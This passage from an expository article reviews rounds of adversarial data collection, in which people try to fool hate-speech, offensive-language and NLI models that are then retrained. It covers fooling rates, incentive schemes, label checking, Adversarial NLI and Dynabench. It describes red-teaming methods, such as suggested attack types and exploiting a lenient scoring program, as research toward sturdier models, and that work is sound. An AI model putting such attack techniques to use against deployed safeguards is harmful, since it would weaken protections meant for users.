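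The fooling rate fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then to 27.8% and 27.7%. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, because the annotators were becoming more skilled.

Their round-by-model grid of macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 for each label) has no zeros because the test sets include entries that did not fool the target. The first target, for example, scored 44.8 on its own round. Low scores in the two projects' grids are therefore not directly comparable, since one project's test sets contain only entries that fooled the target and the other's are mixed.

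The round 4 test set is the most informative because the models targeted in rounds 1 to 3 were neither trained on round 4 data nor attacked in that round. They scored 60.9, 60.9 and 74.8. The model targeted in round 4 scored 76.0, even though it was the one under attack. The detector therefore improved on later attacks, but nearly all of the gain came when the round 2 data was added to its training. That data was also the first to include the label-reversing edits, and a model trained on it alone scored 74.9. This makes it hard to attribute the gain to the number of rounds rather than to the edits, although the round 2 attackers were working against a model that had been repaired after round 1.

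Results were better on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, where accuracy rose from 60% for the first target to 95% for the fourth. The second target was right on 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, so false alarms were a problem here too. By the fourth target, accuracy on harmless cases had reached 93%. But Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be truly independent, because in round 2 they directed annotators to weaknesses similar to those it tests.

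The extra rounds brought no gain in a later test on real posts. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, ran four detectors from this project, one for each round, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Averaged over the years, macro-F1 was 59.8 for the round 1 detector and 55.3, 56.4 and 59.2 for those from rounds 2, 3 and 4. The test used only one collection of posts, but the result is a reason not to treat scores on adversarial tests, including A3's 67.6, as predictions of performance on a real forum.

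The adversarial tests have since become much easier. In *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 89.7 on the combined test set from all four rounds, given the project's definition of hate but no task-specific training.

### What repetition offers a builder, and what it costs

Even if later rounds add little to a test score, a builder has practical reasons to run them.

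A second attack tests the first repair. Dinan and colleagues could see that A1 stopped about two-thirds of the messages in round 2. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's team of in-house attackers, points out that a repair may also introduce new risks. It suggests that continual attack and defence may therefore make a system costlier to break than a single round would.

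Testing repairs requires more equipment than the workshop had. Its breakers worked from a file of predictions, whereas these attackers needed a website that ran the newest model and answered within moments. Vidgen and colleagues say their project would have been impossible without one. Retraining also takes time and experimentation. To build their third target, they tried different mixtures of old and new data and ended up counting each round 2 entry a hundred times. However many rounds a team runs, the last repair goes untested unless someone attacks again, and no one ran a new single-message attack on A3.

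Repetition also pushes attackers towards new failures, because they get no credit for a trick the detector can already handle. The later messages in Dinan and colleagues' data seem to be different, or at least harder. S3, which was never a target, scored 68.6 on round 1, 31.8 on round 2 and 13.7 on round 3. Some of that fall may come from the stricter filter rather than from new ideas, since a better detector lets only harder messages through.

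Repairing the model between rounds makes successful messages harder to collect. At the success rates in the log, attackers needed roughly 10,000 attempts to produce 3,000 successful messages, whereas they would have needed about 4,000 against an unrepaired A0. A success in round 3 took four times as many messages as one in round 1, so a team that pays its attackers for their time should expect to pay more for each example as the model improves.

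Vidgen and colleagues' first argument for working in rounds is that a team can correct its mistakes before the money runs out. After round 2 they noticed that their detector did well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test entries, but scored substantially lower when they held back some annotators' work for testing. The detector had apparently been learning the habits of a small group of writers. They rebuilt their test sets so that about half the entries came from annotators absent from the training data, and they tightened the instructions for the next round. If they had collected all 41,000 entries in one go, they would have learned about the problem only at the end.

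Dinan and colleagues had a similar chance to correct course. Precision on the Wikipedia comments fell from 85% to 79% after the first repair, early enough for them to start asking for harmless messages in round 2. They kept the same design, which at least made their rounds easier to compare. Correcting course also requires people who can recognise a problem during the work. Two experts in online hate oversaw the Vidgen project and reviewed between 760 and about 1,000 disputed entries a round. The team found that checking entries to a deadline put new pressure on the annotation.

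Some developers of language models have found these arguments persuasive. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes repeated attack and repair on a family of small models and credits it with reducing many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. After several rounds, harmful output on the attackers' prompts was 75% lower on average than before any repair. Microsoft gives no figure for the models after one round, so how much of the improvement came from repetition is unknown.

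## Instructing, paying and checking attackers as rounds go by

Attackers write what they are rewarded for. Dinan and colleagues gave credit only for offensive messages that looked safe, and their repaired detectors raised more false alarms. The organiser of a repeated attack has to decide what to pay for, what to tell the attackers and who checks their labels, and can change these decisions after each round. The changes often improve the data, but they also make it harder to interpret a drop in how often attackers fool the model.

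### Paying for examples that teach the model

A fixed fee per example gives workers little reason to write examples harder than the organiser requires. Wallace and colleagues added a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model, but only if other workers confirmed its label. This check discourages false claims of having fooled the model, but the bonus still rewards difficult examples whether or not a model can learn from them.

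Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, tried paying workers for the usefulness of their examples instead. Their scheme, Mechanical Turker Descent, was named after Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers taught a dragon in a text adventure game to follow written commands. For each example, a worker chose up to four game actions, such as "go tower", and wrote an English sentence asking for them. The model had to predict the actions from the sentence.

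Thirty workers took part in each of five rounds, which ran as follows:

1. Each worker wrote at least ten examples within 40 minutes, and saw after each one whether the current model already got it right.
2. The organisers trained 30 models, one per worker, on the shared training data plus that worker's own examples.
3. They scored each model on the other 29 workers' examples and on a shared test set.
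4. They pooled all the new examples, divided them between the shared training data and the shared test set, and began the next round.

The top scorer won $13, the next three $8 each, the next four $3 and the next eleven $1. That makes $60 in bonuses per round, with nothing extra for the bottom eleven. The score of worker *i* among *N* workers was

score(*i*) = [*m* × Σ accuracy of model *i* on worker *j*'s examples + *T* × accuracy of model *i* on the shared test set] / [(*N* − 1) × *m* + *T*]

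where the sum runs over all the other workers *j*, *m* is the size of the smallest submission and *T* is the size of the shared test set. Using *m* for everyone keeps a prolific worker from dominating the other workers' scores.

Suppose three workers write ten examples each and the shared test set has 20, so the formula's denominator is 40. Ann's commands are slightly too hard for the current model. Ben's are so easy that the current model already handles them all. Cara's are so obscure that no other model gets any right.

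| Model | On Ann's examples | On Ben's | On Cara's | On the shared test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | – | 100% | 0% | 60% | (10 + 0 + 12) / 40 = 55% |
| Ben's | 40% | – | 0% | 50% | (4 + 0 + 10) / 40 = 35% |
| Cara's | 40% | 100% | – | 50% | (4 + 10 + 10) / 40 = 60% |

Ben comes last because his examples taught his own model nothing and gave his rivals full marks. Cara's examples taught her model nothing either, but she wins because hers is the only model that is never tested on them. Having more workers stops this tactic. With 30 workers, the denominator becomes 310, and Cara's ten examples can lower a rival's score by about 3 points instead of 25. If Ann's model is ten points better than Cara's on everyone else's examples, Ann now finishes well ahead. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that a saboteur in a large group mainly harms their own model, which has to train on the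 useless examples.

For comparison, other workers received a fixed fee for ten examples in each of five rounds, with no scores or bonuses and without seeing the model's answers. Total spending was the same. The better of two model designs carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly after training on the contest data and 33.4% after training on the fixed-fee data. When contest workers wrote exactly ten examples and never saw the model's answers, accuracy was 38.6%, which preserved 5.2 points of the 8.4-point gain. Showing the answers added 1.6 points, and letting workers write as many examples as they liked added another 1.6.

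Most of the pooled test set came from versions of the contest, so the advantage looks smaller on other tests. On test examples from the fixed-fee workers, the model from the ten-example contest led only 47.8% to 46.1%. On a pilot set, for which workers had described randomly generated actions, it led 37.7% to 34.8%. The contest's shared data had started from that pilot set, which may have helped.

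The difference was clearest on longer commands. The fixed-fee data gave slightly better results than the full contest on commands with one action (65.5% against 63.8%) but much worse results on commands with four (9.4% against 22.6%). One worker who had tried early versions of both jobs described the unrewarded one as "low effort compared to my min maxing on the bonus ones". Since both groups worked for five rounds, the experiment measures the effect of the incentives, not the number of rounds.

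### Four rounds under changing instructions

Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, including training and meetings, so their pay didn't depend on fooling the hate-speech detector. Each round had about 10,000 entries and the same goal, but the instructions changed from round to round.

| Round | Main instructions | Implicit abuse, share of hateful entries | Agreement between checkers | Fooling rate |
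|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack freely | not recorded | not reported | 54.7% |
| 2 | Use suggested types of attack; also write edits that reverse the label | 15% | 0.815 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Start from real hateful posts; continue the edits | 24% | 0.55 | 27.8% |
| 4 | Do the same for an assigned target group | 29% | 0.52 | 27.7% |

In round 1 the annotators had only their own ideas and the detector's live responses to guide them. For round 2 the researchers drew up 22 types of attack from earlier studies of what detectors get wrong. Ten types were hateful, including rhetorical questions, deliberate misspellings and abuse phrased in positive words. The other twelve were harmless texts that a detector might flag, such as swearing for emphasis, replies that quote abuse to condemn it, and complaints about objects ("this cup is totally rubbish").

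When the researchers checked the results, they found two problems. Some annotators had used templates, entering the same sentence repeatedly with a different group each time. In discussions they said that they wanted to cover many groups, and that repeating a successful trick raised their error rates. They were still tempted to chase the score even though they were paid by the hour. The researchers banned templates because a detector can learn the pattern from a few copies, which makes them poor data. Other annotators had tried so hard to fit their assigned type of attack that they wrote things nobody would post, so the new guidance stressed realism.

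In round 3, annotators looked for real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially before entering them. In round 4, each annotator focused on one group, such as Muslims or women, and searched relevant forums for the subtlest abuse. They also looked for harmless posts that were hard to classify, such as neutral discussions of the group.

A German project changed the attackers' job even more from round to round. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, argue that writing attacks by hand is slow and that each annotator has only so many ideas. Their annotators attacked freely in round 1. In round 2 they mainly checked machine translations of entries from the English project that had fooled the German detector. For round 3 the researchers ran the detector on a million newspaper sentences, assuming that newspapers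 rarely print hate speech. It flagged 8,056 sentences. The annotators checked 3,227 of these, and nearly all were false alarms. Round 4 consisted mostly of examples that had been difficult for the detector, edited so that their labels reversed.

### How much of the gain came from better data?

The English detector's score on HateCheck may have risen from 60% to 95% partly because the round 2 attack types resemble HateCheck's tests. Copied test cases can't explain the rise, because Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 matches, about 0.05% of their data, when they ignored capital letters and punctuation.

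The researchers also trained separate models on each round's data. Their macro-F1 scores give a better idea of what each round contributed:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 69.6 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 (target in round 3) | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 (target in round 4) | 92.0 | 76.0 |

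Training on round 4 data gave a score about five points lower on the round 4 test than training on round 2 data. If the main benefit came from attackers adapting to newer models, the latest data should help most on the latest test.

Better data design is a plausible alternative explanation. Besides the edits, round 2 introduced the suggested attacks, and half of its entries were hateful, compared with 65% in round 1. The researchers did not give the round 2 instructions to people attacking the original detector, so the effect of these changes cannot be separated from that of the first repair.

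Keeping the older data helped on the round 1 test, where the model trained only on round 2 data scored about 11 points below the cumulative models. But a model trained once on each entry from the older datasets and all four rounds scored 72.9 on the round 4 test, below the model trained only on round 2 data. The older datasets contained 468,928 entries and probably outweighed the new ones, which may be why giving round 2 extra weight helped.

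To control for the amount of data, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from one round at a time to their original training data. The original data alone had given 76.8% accuracy on the German HateCheck. The samples from rounds 1, 2 and 4 raised accuracy by 2.8, 1.2 and 1.3 points, and the sample from round 3 lowered it by 2.1. Adding 800 examples drawn from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points. The full training set, nearly ten times as large as each sample, raised it by 12.2.

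Some of this advantage comes from balance. About 74% of round 2's examples were hateful and 98.5% of round 3's were harmless, so either sample alone pushed the detector too far in one direction. Balance cannot explain all of it, because the samples from rounds 1 and 4 were less lopsided and still added under three points each. The researchers credit the mixture of methods. But each method was used against a different version of the detector, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of repetition either. It still gives no reason to think that the newest data is always the most useful.

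### Checking labels on harder examples

As a model improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose attackers mislabel five of every hundred entries and the model gets all five right, so that they look like failures. If the model also makes 50 real errors, one in eleven apparent failures is false. Once repairs have reduced the real errors to ten, one in three is false. Adding apparent failures to the training data unchecked would teach the model the wrong labels.

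From round 2, three to five other annotators checked every newly written entry that fooled the English detector. One other person checked each edit, and experts settled the disputes. The agreement figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Vidgen and colleagues link the drop after round 2 to the growing share of implicit abuse, which people tend to disagree about. The drop may partly reflect disagreements about things other than whether an entry is hateful, because the calculation also counts cases where a checker found an entry unrealistic or thought it belonged to another type of hate.

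Agreement doesn't have to fall in later rounds. The German annotators were told to avoid borderline cases, and after round 1 the researchers clarified three points that had caused many disputes: which migrants counted as a protected group, how to treat quoted hate speech, and what to do with threats against nobody in particular. An expert then brought the round 1 examples into line with the new rules. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.83 in round 1, 0.99 for the few newly written examples in round 2 and 0.89 in round 4. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) extended the English project with three rounds on hate expressed through emoji. They asked for entries that were clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and agreement stayed at 0.90 or slightly above on a third measure. The three measures are not interchangeable, but the trends suggest that agreement depends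 heavily on what attackers are asked to write. A drawback of asking for clear examples is that moderators also have to decide about unclear ones.

A strict checking rule has a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues barred writers from checking and had at least three workers label each example without seeing the writer's answer. If the three disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed. They discarded 30% of examples in standard collection, 35% in static and 37% in dynamic. Having a model to attack therefore accounts for most of the extra discards, and repairing it accounts for only about two points. Some of the discarded examples were presumably wrong, but others may have been correct and difficult.

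Attackers can exploit automatic checking as well as the model. At a 2022 contest, teams wrote questions to fool a model that answers by picking out words from a passage. The scoring program accepted the model's answer if it shared enough words with the team's. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan describe a question about what a film producer was working on. The answer was a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the program gave the model credit for naming the original. By the team's count, the program missed ten successful attacks in 100 questions. The team then exploited the model's preference for short answers, for example by asking for the "full location" of a story. They admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural.

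### What moves the fooling rate besides the model

The model in that contest never changed, so any change in the fooling rate had to come from something else. One team member, working alone, fooled it with none of the questions in the first session and then with 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. Practice is the obvious explanation, though the sample is small, at 43 questions in all. Pairs of annotators, who were not always the same two people, stayed close to 60% throughout.

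Preparation also seems to matter. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) describe a team, including several linguists, that listed possible attacks and tried them out before the contest. Its success rate was 62%, pending the organisers' checks, while the scoring program counted 47 successes in 100 for Romero Diaz and colleagues. The two teams faced the same model, and the 15-point gap between them is more than twice the fall between rounds 2 and 3 of the English hate-speech project.

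The two teams disagree about working in groups. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that attacks succeeded more often with several people present. Romero Diaz and colleagues measured the time spent and found that each success took about 26 person-minutes for people working alone, 46 for pairs and 74 for groups of three. Better tools can also make attackers more successful. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports that giving crowd workers a program that suggests questions raised the verified fooling rate and saved time per success, even though the target model was the same in every condition.

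Instructions can have a larger effect than any of these. When Kirk and colleagues told annotators to include emoji, the fooling rate rose by 35 points to over 60%. The annotators were exploiting a weakness that earlier rounds had barely tested. The new target had not become worse at detecting ordinary hate speech, since its F1 on the earlier text-only tests was still about 85.

The rate then fell by 24 points after one repair and by one point after the next. By the last round, annotators had mostly switched from replacing words with emoji to using irony and mockery, so the small second drop could mean either that the second repair achieved little or that the attackers had adapted to it. A fixed test helps to separate these explanations, and on the combined emoji test sets, most of the benefit came from the first repair. That repair used about 2,000 emoji entries and raised F1 from 49.0 to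 76.9. F1 was 76.2 and 75.5 after the next two repairs.

In the original four rounds, the annotators' growing skill would have raised the rate, but half of the 20 joined only for the last four weeks. The edits probably lowered the rate, because annotators wrote them without seeing how the detector responded. The published rates seem to include the edits, since the overall rate of 36.6% matches the average of the four rounds only if they are counted. Round 1 had no edits and half the entries in round 2 were edits, so some of the fall from 54.7% to 34.3% between those rounds may be due to the edits and not the repair. Kiela and colleagues give a verified rate of 43.9% for a dataset of exactly the same size from the same project, and it is unclear why this differs from 36.6%.

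*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such rates can be compared. The attacks must have the same kinds of goal, the researchers must count success in the same way, and the judges must be accurate enough that their errors do not distort the comparison. The paper is about attacks on generative AI, but its argument applies equally to rounds of data collection.

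Whether a success rate is counted per message or per task matters most when attackers get several tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the third round of Dinan and colleagues' project, 18.3% of messages got past the detectors, and workers had two tries at each point. The formula gives a 33% chance of winning a point, and workers won 32% of them. Nie and colleagues allowed more tries in later rounds and also raised the pay. Allowing more tries changes any rate counted per task instead of per message.

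Judges' errors can create a difference where none exists. The recorded rate is

recorded rate = *h* × real rate + *f* × (1 − real rate)

where *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failed attacks that the judge mistakes for successes. Suppose that half of all attacks really succeed against each of two systems. With *h* at 76% and *f* at 16%, the judge records a rate of 46%. With *h* at 90% and *f* at 30%, the recorded rate is 60%, although the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. The same thing could happen between two rounds if the later examples are harder to judge, and the fall in agreement among the English checkers suggests that theirs were.

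The best safeguard is to have people attack an unrepaired model at the same time. Wallace and colleagues did this by running static collection, where the model is left unrepaired, alongside dynamic collection, where it is repaired between rounds. They ran both at the same time of day and let nobody take part in both. Over 20 rounds, the fooling rate stayed roughly level for the unrepaired model and fell for the repaired one. A general change in skill or effort should have affected both, so the repairs are the most likely cause of the difference. Practice also seems to have mattered less among the 104 workers who attacked the unrepaired model than for the lone annotator in the 2022 contest.

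To avoid paying a second group of attackers, researchers can run the original model on the messages that people write to fool the repaired one, as Dinan and colleagues did. This comparison tends to favour the original, because the attackers are looking for weaknesses in the repaired model. If the repaired model still makes fewer errors, the repairs have probably worked.

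## Replacing the attacked model and keeping a test set from each round

The hate-speech projects repeatedly repaired one detector, but Nie and colleagues also changed the kind of model under attack. For Adversarial NLI, workers attacked BERT in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa in the second and third, and the researchers set aside a new test set each round. They wanted training data that would correct the models' weaknesses and a benchmark they could extend whenever models began to do well on it.

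### Write, fool, verify, retrain

A writer on Mechanical Turk received a short passage and one of the three NLI labels, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label. The writer could keep trying until the model mislabeled a hypothesis, with a limit of five tries in round 1 and ten in the later rounds.

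One passage described *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The writer's hypothesis was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". This was true in 2019 because there were two films, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

When the model got a writer's example wrong, the writer explained why it had probably made the mistake, and two other workers labelled the example. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a verified failure. Otherwise a third worker helped to settle the label, and the researchers discarded any examples still in dispute. They paid a bonus for verified failures and raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

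Each round's test set has 1,000 or 1,200 verified failures, with the three labels in equal numbers. Some come from "exclusive" writers whose work never entered the training data, so a model cannot do well on them just by learning how particular people write. The training sets also include the many hypotheses that did not fool the model, whose labels nobody checked. When the researchers trained on equal amounts of each kind, the model performed much better with the verified failures, and in the later rounds it performed at chance when trained on the unchecked examples alone.

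The round 1 target was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2, the researchers trained several RoBERTa models on the same data plus the round 1 examples and a set of claims from the FEVER fact-checking project. The system picked one at random for each turn, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Round 3 used a similar group of RoBERTa models that were also trained on the round 2 examples.

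### Fewer successful attacks, with several possible causes

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Fooling rate before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified fooling rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Average tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
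| Average time per verified failure | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s | 337 s |

The verified fooling rate fell by more than half after round 1, but much of that drop might have happened without any repair. The target had also changed from BERT to RoBERTa, with the FEVER claims added to its training data. A RoBERTa model with those claims and no adversarial training got 54% of the round 1 test set right, although that set consists entirely of examples that BERT got wrong.

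The number of tries is a poor measure of difficulty here because the researchers doubled the limit after round 1. The higher limit alone would raise the average number of tries. It could also lower the fooling rate, since the extra tries went to passages on which a writer had already failed five times.

Rounds 2 and 3 had the same kind of target and the same limit, but different texts. The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, and round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to instructions and some longer passages from an older NLI dataset. The verified rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 8.07% in round 2 to 6.92% in round 3, but the rate on the other texts was about 9%, so the overall rate rose slightly. The drop on Wikipedia passages is the closest the project comes to measuring the effect of one repair, and even this comparison assumes that the writers were equally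 good and the passages equally hard in both rounds.

Checking also mattered more as the models improved. Checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent failures in round 1 and about 49% in each later round. Without this step, the estimate of RoBERTa's error rate would have been roughly twice as high.

### What the new training data taught

The project's main result on repair is RoBERTa's accuracy after each round's data was added to its training set. Random guessing would score 33% on the adversarial tests.

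| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| The same and round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| The same and rounds 1–2 (target in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| The same and rounds 1–3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

The scores of 19.3 and 20.4 are from the models under attack, so the selection effect lowered them. They are above zero because a writer had to fool only the one model the system had picked for that turn.

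Training the model on data from the same round raised accuracy on the round 2 and round 3 tests by about 25 points. Data from earlier rounds did not improve accuracy. On the round 3 test, RoBERTa scored 22.4 with no adversarial training and 20.4 after training on data from rounds 1 and 2.

That may be unfair to the earlier rounds, because the round 3 writers were choosing examples that beat exactly this kind of model. BERT gives a cleaner comparison, since nobody attacked it after round 1. Its score on the round 3 test was 28.8 with ordinary training data, 29.3 after adding round 1, 33.4 after adding round 2 and 46.1 after adding round 3. So two rounds of repair gave BERT fewer than five points against attacks from a later round, and the later round's own data gave it almost 13. (Round 3 also had more than twice as much training data as round 2 and was the only round with the new kinds of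 text.)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 91% after the repairs, whereas the offensive-language detector had done worse on ordinary comments with every repair. Later rounds also improved RoBERTa's score on the round 1 test. The benefit did not come only from having more examples. In another comparison, the researchers kept the training set the same size and replaced part of the ordinary data with adversarial data. Accuracy on development examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% for round 2, and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3, with almost no change on SNLI or MultiNLI.

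Results on tests from outside the project were mixed. On a set of stress tests for NLI, adversarial training raised RoBERTa's score for numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 but hardly changed its scores for negation and misleading word overlap. The numerical gain may not reflect better reasoning, because Liu, Schwartz and Smith had found that three simple rules could score above 80% on that challenge set.

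Two other results suggest that the models also learned things the researchers did not want them to learn. The first comes from the exclusive writers, whose examples appear only in the test sets. Before any adversarial training, RoBERTa scored 32.8 on the combined adversarial tests and 33.7 on the exclusive writers' examples. After all three rounds, it scored 53.7 and 49.7, a gain of about 21 points on the combined tests but only 16 on the exclusive writers' examples. Nie and colleagues call the difference between the final scores negligible, but it was absent at the start and grew as more of the other writers' work was added to training. BERT shows the same pattern.

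A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on the three tests. With the passages it scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4, so reading them added only about two points on rounds 2 and 3. The researchers explain that these test sets are so hard that even the best models could do little better than guess from the hypothesis. To check that the training data were not to blame, they trained a model on the adversarial data alone, and it reached about 86% on MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores were still ten or more points above chance on the first two rounds and nearly as far above it on the third. A similar model trained on hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI stayed at chance or below, so the adversarial writers had avoided the telltale wording of those older datasets but introduced some of their own.

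### What kinds of reasoning fooled the models

If a repair works, the next round's attackers should have less success with the same trick and turn to others. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) looks for this shift. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging the 3,200 development examples, all verified failures, with one or more kinds of reasoning that a person would need to find the right label. A second annotator went through 200 of the examples and agreed with 92% of the decisions about broad categories.

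| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | about 40% |
| "Basic" inferences, such as negation, comparison and word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | about 42% |
| Outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | about 73% |

Williams and colleagues warn that the kind of text probably has a large effect, and their figures allow a check. Numbers played a part in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples, which is about 873 of 2,200 if the figure covers all three rounds, as it appears to. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793 of these, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%. From the first three columns alone, one would conclude that the repairs taught the models to handle numbers and drove attackers to other things. Williams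 and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small fall in round 2.

On Wikipedia passages, then, the share of failures that involve numbers barely changed. The steep fall in round 3 comes from the new texts. Only 3.5% of the fiction examples and 10.5% of the how-to examples involved numbers, presumably because stories and instructions have fewer dates than encyclopedia entries.

The models may still have got better with numbers, since the tags describe shares of a shrinking total. On Wikipedia passages, the verified fooling rate fell from 18.3% to 6.9%. If the development examples are typical, failures that involved numbers fell from about 7.5% of all submitted examples to just under 3%, about the same proportional drop as for failures in general.

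The change in basic inferences is better evidence that attackers adapted, because it happened mostly between rounds 1 and 2, when the texts were of the same kind. The later rise to 50.2% again seems to come from the new texts. But the target also changed from BERT to RoBERTa between rounds 1 and 2, so writers may have been responding to a different model's weaknesses rather than to a repair. The last column is also based on only 200 examples, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

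### A benchmark that penalises its own target

Adversarial NLI can show how the choice of target affects a ranking of models, because the target changed partway through. It compares three models trained on the same data, including all the adversarial rounds. One of them, XLNet, was another strong model of the time that writers never attacked.

| | MultiNLI | Round 1 test (BERT attacked) | Round 2 test (RoBERTa attacked) | Round 3 test (RoBERTa attacked) |
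|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 5 points on MultiNLI and by 16 on the round 1 test, which was built from BERT's failures. On the tests from the last two rounds, which were built from RoBERTa's failures, its lead shrinks to less than one point. RoBERTa would therefore look far better than BERT if only round 1 were reported, but about equal if only the last two rounds were.

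Nie and colleagues report that both BERT and XLNet outperform RoBERTa when RoBERTa is the target, but for BERT this depends on the training data. A BERT model trained on all three rounds but not on the FEVER claims scored 49.0 on round 2 and 46.1 on round 3, slightly above RoBERTa. With equal training data, only XLNet is ahead. Its 1.8-point lead on round 2 could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 examples, but its four-point lead on round 3 is less likely to be. Retraining on a round's examples had evidently removed most of RoBERTa's disadvantage as the target, but perhaps not all of it. Nie and colleagues think some of RoBERTa's weaknesses may come from its original training text, in which case more adversarial examples would not fix them.

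Phang and colleagues tested more models, all trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most of them performed at chance, while RoBERTa scored well below chance. In their larger filtering experiment, almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none moved up.

They offer another reason for unstable rankings, unrelated to bias. The strongest filters made the two NLI datasets so hard that all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, and a handful of answers could change the order. A handful could also change the order in the round 2 column above, where 2.4 points separate first from last.

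### Lost coverage, and what keeping every round can restore

Bowman and Dahl want a clear improvement on a benchmark to carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. The benchmark must therefore cover the full range of language the task involves, which a set of one model's failures cannot do. They point out that any imperfect model looks hopeless when tested only on its own errors. They also describe how a developer might train a new model on text the attacked model had not read, just to make its errors different.

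Keeping a test set from each round meets part of the objection. Suppose the round 1 target fails on examples involving dates and the repaired model handles them. The round 2 test will contain few such examples, so a later model that has lost that ability will lose little accuracy there, but its score on the round 1 test will fall. No round will ever test a skill that the first target already had, so a benchmark also needs ordinary examples, which is why the MultiNLI column belongs in the table.

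Kiela and colleagues accept much of this, so they advise continuing to score models on old rounds and fixed tests, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. They also recommend training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data. They cite question-answering experiments in which models trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones, but models trained on both did not.

Kiela and colleagues also suggest attacking a mixed group of models, which is a sensible precaution, but the case for it is weaker than it sounds. They concede that such a group can stand in for future models only if its members are already good at the task. Phang and colleagues considered a similar mixture for automatic filtering and noted that it would still favour examples on which people disagree about the label, since every filter they tried did so. Kiela and colleagues were also reassured that, in their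 view, results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models. But a lead over BERT there went from 16 points to less than one, which seems like a dramatic difference.

The critics also face a practical problem. Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to detect real differences between good models, which is hard to do with easy examples. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but it takes about a hundred times as many test examples to detect. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. They say that tests must become much harder, much larger or both. Adversarial collection is one of the cheaper ways to get hard examples, so it probably makes sense to collect both adversarial and ordinary examples and report the two scores separately.

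### A platform for further rounds

Each new round needs a live model, a website and a supply of writers. Facebook's AI laboratory built Dynabench to provide the model and the website. It announced the platform in September 2020 in *Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020), and argued that how easily people fool a system is a better guide to its quality than a fixed test.

A writer types an example in the browser and immediately sees the target model's answer and which words influenced it. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. Researchers can recruit volunteers through the site or connect it to paid workers. The first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech, each with several rounds of data either collected or planned.

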